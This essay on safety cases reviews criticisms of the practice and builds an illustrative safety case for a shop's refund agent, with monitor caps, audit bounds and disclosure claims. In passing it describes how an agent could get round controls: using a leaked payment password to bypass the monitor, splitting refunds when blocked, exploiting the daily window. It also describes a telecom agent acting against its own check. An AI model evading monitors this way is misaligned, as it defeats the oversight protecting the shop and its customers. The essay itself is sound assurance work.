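The most serious criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names three weaknesses in current practice: confirmation bias, cases written after the system is built, and cases that serve only as paperwork. Hawkins and colleagues had earlier said that many of the problems with safety cases were highlighted by the Nimrod Review of 2009, an inquiry into a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people.

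Large safety cases are harder to review. Yu and colleagues report that a safety case for air traffic control can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers first have to find the argument, and may end up checking the presentation instead of the reasoning, so they could easily miss a false side-claim.

Hawkins replies that developers should change the process, concentrate on risks and look for ways the system may be unsafe, and that better notations and tools won't make the biggest difference. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team write a *countercase*, an argument that the top claim is false. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. Barrett and colleagues recommend that some of the challengers come from outside the company.

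Yu and colleagues tested four language models from 2024 and 2025 as reviewers. DeepSeek-R1 did best, ahead of GPT-4.1, but the models sometimes invented problems or gave advice too general to use. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. Current models would probably do better.

These replies are reasonable, but there is little evidence for them. Bloomfield and Rushby say that safety cases have worked well for traditional critical systems, but that they have seen safety cases flounder with machine learning. Such experience is some evidence, but it can't separate the effect of the written argument from that of careful engineers and strict regulators. The firmest result is Graydon and Holloway's negative finding that methods for calculating confidence can go wrong.

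### Frontier AI and established practice

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks for frontier models. Feakins and colleagues argue that the resulting research uses the name and relies on much of the reputation of safety cases without adopting enough of the practice. One of their reasons is that advocates justify safety cases for AI by their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. If AI developers leave out the methods those industries use, that record is no longer a reason to trust the results.

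Feakins and colleagues identify timing as the biggest departure from established practice, in which engineers start a safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system is retired. Work on frontier AI concentrates on the decision to deploy a finished model. They compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They also object to a separate "pretraining safety case", because choices made in training affect what developers later have to control.

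Critics in AI safety object to safety cases on other grounds. Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they distort how people think about risk, and that developers would do better to collect evidence. Bowen and colleagues say that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development, and that no safety-critical industry stops evaluating a system when it goes into use.

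That answer defends the established method well, but anyone who gives it concedes much of the complaint about current AI safety cases. It also doesn't remove the incentive behind Greenblatt's worry, because a company that wants to release a model will want its safety case to succeed no matter when it starts writing it.

The comparison with aircraft is also limited because engineers choose the thickness of a wing, while developers have to train a frontier model before they can discover what it can do, so more of their evidence has to come late. A shop building a refund agent is closer to the aircraft designer, because it can decide before writing any code whether the refund tool accepts an amount from the model or looks up the price itself. If it starts its safety case at that point and finds that a side-claim about valid calls is false, it can still change the design of the tool.

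## A safety case for the refund agent

The shop's refund agent is simple enough for its safety case to fit on a few pages. Suppose the shop has fixed the faults found earlier. The refund tool now takes an order number and an amount, reads the buyer and the purchase date from the order database, and sends the money back to whoever paid. All figures about the shop below are illustrative.

### The flawed version

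A developer in a hurry might write this:

1. Every tool call matched its schema. (Evidence: the validator's log.)
2. The gateway authorised every tool call. (Evidence: the gateway's log.)
3. Therefore, the agent is safe. **(This step fails.)**

Both logs may be accurate, but step 3 depends on the warrant that every valid, authorised call is harmless. The coffee machine refund is a counterexample, so more log entries would not repair the argument.

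"Safe" is also undefined here. Published templates start from the harm instead. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) list the ways attackers could use a model, choose test tasks to represent those attacks, and connect the results to a claim about risk.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) contains the closest published example to the shop's case, an imaginary refund agent with invented test results. Each claim about a failure rate gets a threshold before testing starts. In 25 forced attempts, no refund over the limit goes through, but Srivastava still counts the claim about such refunds as unresolved, because the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.7% and the threshold is 10%. After the developers add an independent check on the server, 60 clean attempts lower the upper bound to 6.0%, which meets the threshold. The agent still gets only a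 30-day pilot on 5% of requests, because there is no evidence from realistic use that it never completes an unauthorised refund.

### The repaired version

The shop's case covers one configuration for 90 days: a named model version, prompt, set of tools, policy and payment service. Reviewers need that definition to know what the case is about, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out. For refunds, the case makes two top claims:

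- The shop never loses more than $20,000 in refunds in a calendar day.
- Wrong refunds cost the shop no more than about $620 a month on average.

The claims that support them are of four kinds (all figures illustrative):

| Claim | Kind | Evidence | Trusted base | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor's code allows no refund over $500 and no more than 40 a day | proved | a machine-checked proof | proof checker, compiler | The gateway runs a different version of the code |
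| The shop pays at most $20,000 a day in refunds | enforced under assumptions | the proof, and failed attempts to pay refunds by other routes | gateway, counter, clock, payment service | A staff script pays refunds without the gateway |
| Money goes only to the recorded buyer, within 90 days of the recorded purchase | enforced under assumptions | code review and tests of the refund tool | refund tool, order database | The record is wrong |
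| At most 0.1% of refunds are wrong | measured | 3,000 audited refunds, none wrong | random selection, auditors | The auditors can't detect customers' lies |
| The rules say what the shop meant | judged | the manager's answers to 50 worked cases | the manager's knowledge of the shop | Nobody thought of gift cards |
| The shop can bear these losses | judged | the owner's review of the accounts | the accounts | Several bad days pass before anyone notices |

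The only proved claim is about code. The claim about money in the next row depends on a clock, a counter and another company's payment service, and whether customers deserve their refunds has to be measured.

### What the limits prove about money

Suppose *n* refunds go out in a day. Let *v*<sub>*i*</sub> be the amount that the monitor checks for refund *i*, and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> the amount that the payment service pays. Then

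*w*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub> = *v*<sub>1</sub> + … + *v*<sub>*n*</sub> ≤ 500*n* ≤ 500 × 40 = 20,000.

The two inequalities are the monitor's limits. The equality is an assumption about the world, namely that every refund passes the monitor and the amount paid equals the amount checked.

So two syntactic checks support a claim about consequences. The bound holds even if the model ignores its instructions and every customer lies.

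The safety case fails if either assumption is false. If someone has left a password for the payment service where the agent can find it, the agent can issue refunds without any limit. The shop can lose $40,000 if the service pays every refund twice, or if it treats the number as an amount in a currency worth twice as much.

Even when both assumptions hold, the limit applies only to each calendar day. The agent could issue 40 refunds just before midnight and 40 just after, so the shop could lose $40,000 within an hour. To limit losses over any 24 hours, the monitor would have to count refunds over a moving window.

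The cap can also cause harm. If people with false stories use up all 40 refunds early in the day, honest customers get none for the rest of that day unless a staff member takes over. An agent that refused every request would satisfy the cap, so a shop that cares about wrongly refused customers needs a separate claim about them.

The cap can't support the claim that refunds go to people who are entitled to them. Forty $500 refunds total $20,000 regardless of how many of the customers were entitled to the money.

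### What an audit can show about entitlement

An audit can use facts that are not available to the monitor. For a random sample of refunds, staff could ask for the item back and inspect it, which would have exposed the customer who lied about the coffee grinder. They should count an item that never arrives as a wrong refund, since customers who lied are the least likely to send anything back.

Suppose staff audit 3,000 refunds and find none wrong. Let *p* be the true share of wrong refunds. If the audited cases are independent and representative, the chance that all 3,000 are right is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%:

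(1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup> = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/3000</sup> ≈ 0.000998

That is about 0.1%, or 10 in 10,000. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer.

The 0.1% figure is an upper bound on the rate of wrong refunds, not an estimate of it. The true rate could be zero, but if it were above 0.1%, an audit of 3,000 refunds would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no wrong ones. One wrong refund would have raised the bound to about 0.16%.

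At 40 refunds a day, the agent needs at least 75 days to produce 3,000 cases. A bound ten times lower would take about 30,000 cases and more than two years, so a small shop can't use this kind of audit to support claims about very rare errors.

The calculation also fails if the cases aren't independent. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, studied 456 recorded runs of a telecom service agent, with four attempts at each of 114 tasks. The agent never broke the rule against making more than one tool call in a message. Treating all 456 runs as independent gives an upper bound of about 0.7% on the violation rate, but attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, so Huang counts the 114 tasks instead and gets 2.6%. If the shop's 3,000 refunds came from 600 customers with five each, counting customers instead of refunds would give a cautious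 bound of 0.5%.

The auditors also have to recognise wrong refunds. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. If the shop's auditors catch only half of the wrong refunds, the bound doubles to 0.2%. If they read only the agent's records, they will never catch a lie about a broken grinder, and the audit sets no bound on refunds based on such lies.

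Checking only whether the agent followed a rule isn't enough either. Huang's telecom agent had to check a customer's data usage before selling a top-up, and it did so in all 181 runs where the rule applied. In one of those runs, it read twice that the customer had plenty of data left, said so, and still sold the top-up.

Three later changes can make a sound audit irrelevant:

- *A new model version.* The 3,000 cases show how often the old model made mistakes. The new one may do better or worse.
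- *Different customers.* If the shop audited in spring and then starts selling expensive cameras, both the stories and the temptation to lie may change.
- *Deliberate manipulation.* Someone who finds a story that always works will use it again and tell others. The next 40 refunds may then all be wrong, although the audit was accurate when the shop did it.

The $20,000 cap survives all three.

### Adding the email tool

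Suppose the agent issues no refunds one day but emails 200 customers somebody else's order history. The shop loses nothing on refunds, so both top claims about money remain true. An email quota would limit how many people the agent could harm, but no field in an email call measures how severe the harm would be.

This can happen without an attack on the agent. The calendar agent in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* revealed a medical appointment while carrying out an ordinary request.

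The case therefore needs separate claims about disclosure. Srivastava's example also treats disclosure separately, with a control that restricts every data query to the logged-in customer and a test of 60 forced attempts to reach other accounts. Srivastava classes this harm as irreversible, which brings in stricter rules, such as requiring that the team that built the agent not be the only one to test it. That seems right for the shop, which might recover a mistaken payment but can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address.

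The shop might add these claims (figures again illustrative):

| Claim | Kind | Evidence | Trusted base | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never holds another customer's data when it writes an email | enforced under assumptions | failed attempts to open other people's orders | login service, order tool, a fresh conversation for each customer | The agent keeps notes between conversations |
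| At most 0.1% of emails disclose something to the wrong person | measured | 3,000 audited emails, none wrong | random selection, auditors | An old address now belongs to somebody else |
| The payment service sends no receipts to recently changed addresses | measured | test refunds on accounts with new addresses | payment service | The service changes its settings |

The claim about what data the agent holds is particularly useful because it also covers the agent's chat replies, which a monitor like the one by Sankar and colleagues doesn't check. An agent that has never read another customer's order can't copy it into a reply or an email.

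The claim doesn't cover the customer's own data, which the wrong person may read even if the message goes to the right address. The shop could avoid much of this risk by replacing the free text with a fixed message that asks the customer to log in.

### Why the numbers don't multiply

A developer may want to assign a probability to each row of the evidence table and multiply them. Suppose a language model and a member of staff both check each proposed refund, and the model misses 10% of wrong refunds while the staff member misses 20%. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that both will miss 2% of wrong refunds.

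That is correct only if their mistakes are independent. Without that assumption, the two figures show only that the share of wrong refunds missed by both reviewers is between 0% and 10%. The worst case is quite plausible because both read the same customer's story, and a lie that convinces one may well convince the other.

Huang found this kind of overlap in the telecom runs. The benchmark's scoring marked 231 runs as failures, and a warning system trained on those scores flagged 183. If the two had been independent, about 93 runs would have been on both lists, but 161 were. Huang concludes that sources with shared labels count as one piece of evidence.

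Dependence between two claims matters less when an argument needs both to be true. Suppose the refund audit and the email audit each show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of an error is at most 0.1%. Huang proves that one can add such bounds, and add the 5% doubts about them, without assuming independence. For a customer who gets one refund and one email, the chance that either is wrong is then at most 0.2%, with at least 90% confidence. Assuming independence would raise the confidence only to 90.25%.

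With at most 40 refunds a day, up to $500 each, and at most 0.1% of them wrong, the shop loses at most $20 a day on average, or $620 in a 31-day month. This average holds even if errors come in groups, provided that the 0.1% bound holds, but the loss in a bad month again depends on whether errors are independent.

The owner may prefer a limit on the chance of a large loss, such as at most a 1% chance of losing more than $2,000 in a month. To lose that much, the shop would have to pay at least five wrong refunds out of 1,240. If errors are independent, the chance of that is at most 0.9%, so the shop can make the claim. If they aren't, the chance could be up to 25% with the same average, because one dishonest customer or one misread rule could cause five wrong refunds together. The shop has no good argument that its errors are independent, so its top claim is about the average.

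A proof doesn't enter this calculation as a probability such as 99%, because the doubt is about its assumptions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence that is valid under different conditions. The proof about the monitor holds for any model and any customer, but the audit covers only one model and 75 days of customers. The $620 figure uses both, so it applies only under the audit's conditions.

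### When to reopen the case

A safety case can become out of date while the agent continues to pass every test it passed at launch. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls this evidence decay and recommends stating in advance which changes end the validity of which evidence. For the shop, the list might be:

| Change | What the shop must reopen | What still stands |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | both audits | the proof, the daily cap |
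| The shop starts selling to new kinds of customers | both audits, the manager's worked cases | the proof, the daily cap |
| Someone finds a trick that wins wrong refunds | the refund audit | the proof, the daily cap |
| The manager changes a rule or a limit | the proof, the daily cap, the worked cases, the refund audit | the limit on whose orders the agent can read |
| A developer adds a tool or a payment password | the daily cap, the claims about disclosure | the proof |
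| The payment company updates its software | the daily cap, the test of receipts | the proof, the worked cases |

The provider's update is the easiest change to miss. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that companies often depend on models that others maintain and may change without notice. The shop should ask for a fixed version of the model if the provider offers one, and record the model version with every refund.

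Srivastava bases the response to a change on how large the change is and how heavily a piece of evidence depends on the changed part. Somebody then confirms the evidence, repeats the test or stops relying on it. In the imaginary refund agent, a small edit to the prompt affects nothing, while a major model change invalidates the evidence that the server blocks refunds over the limit. Invalidating that evidence seems too strict if the testers sent their requests straight to the server, because the model then had no part in the result. Srivastava describes these dependencies as illustrative and leaves open how to treat many small edits that add up to a large one, a problem the shop's 90-day limit addresses crudely.

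The safety case also needs another review when the shop adds a safeguard. Huang doesn't apply test results from an agent without a gate to the same agent with one. If the shop adds a rule that blocks some refunds, the agent might respond by splitting one refund into two, and the old audit contains no such cases.

After a model update, the shop must restart its count of clean refunds from zero. About 300 clean cases, or eight days at the full quota, support a bound of 1%, which allows an average loss of up to $200 a day. Until the count reaches 3,000, staff can approve each refund before the shop pays it. The auditors can then record what the agent proposed, including the mistakes staff caught.
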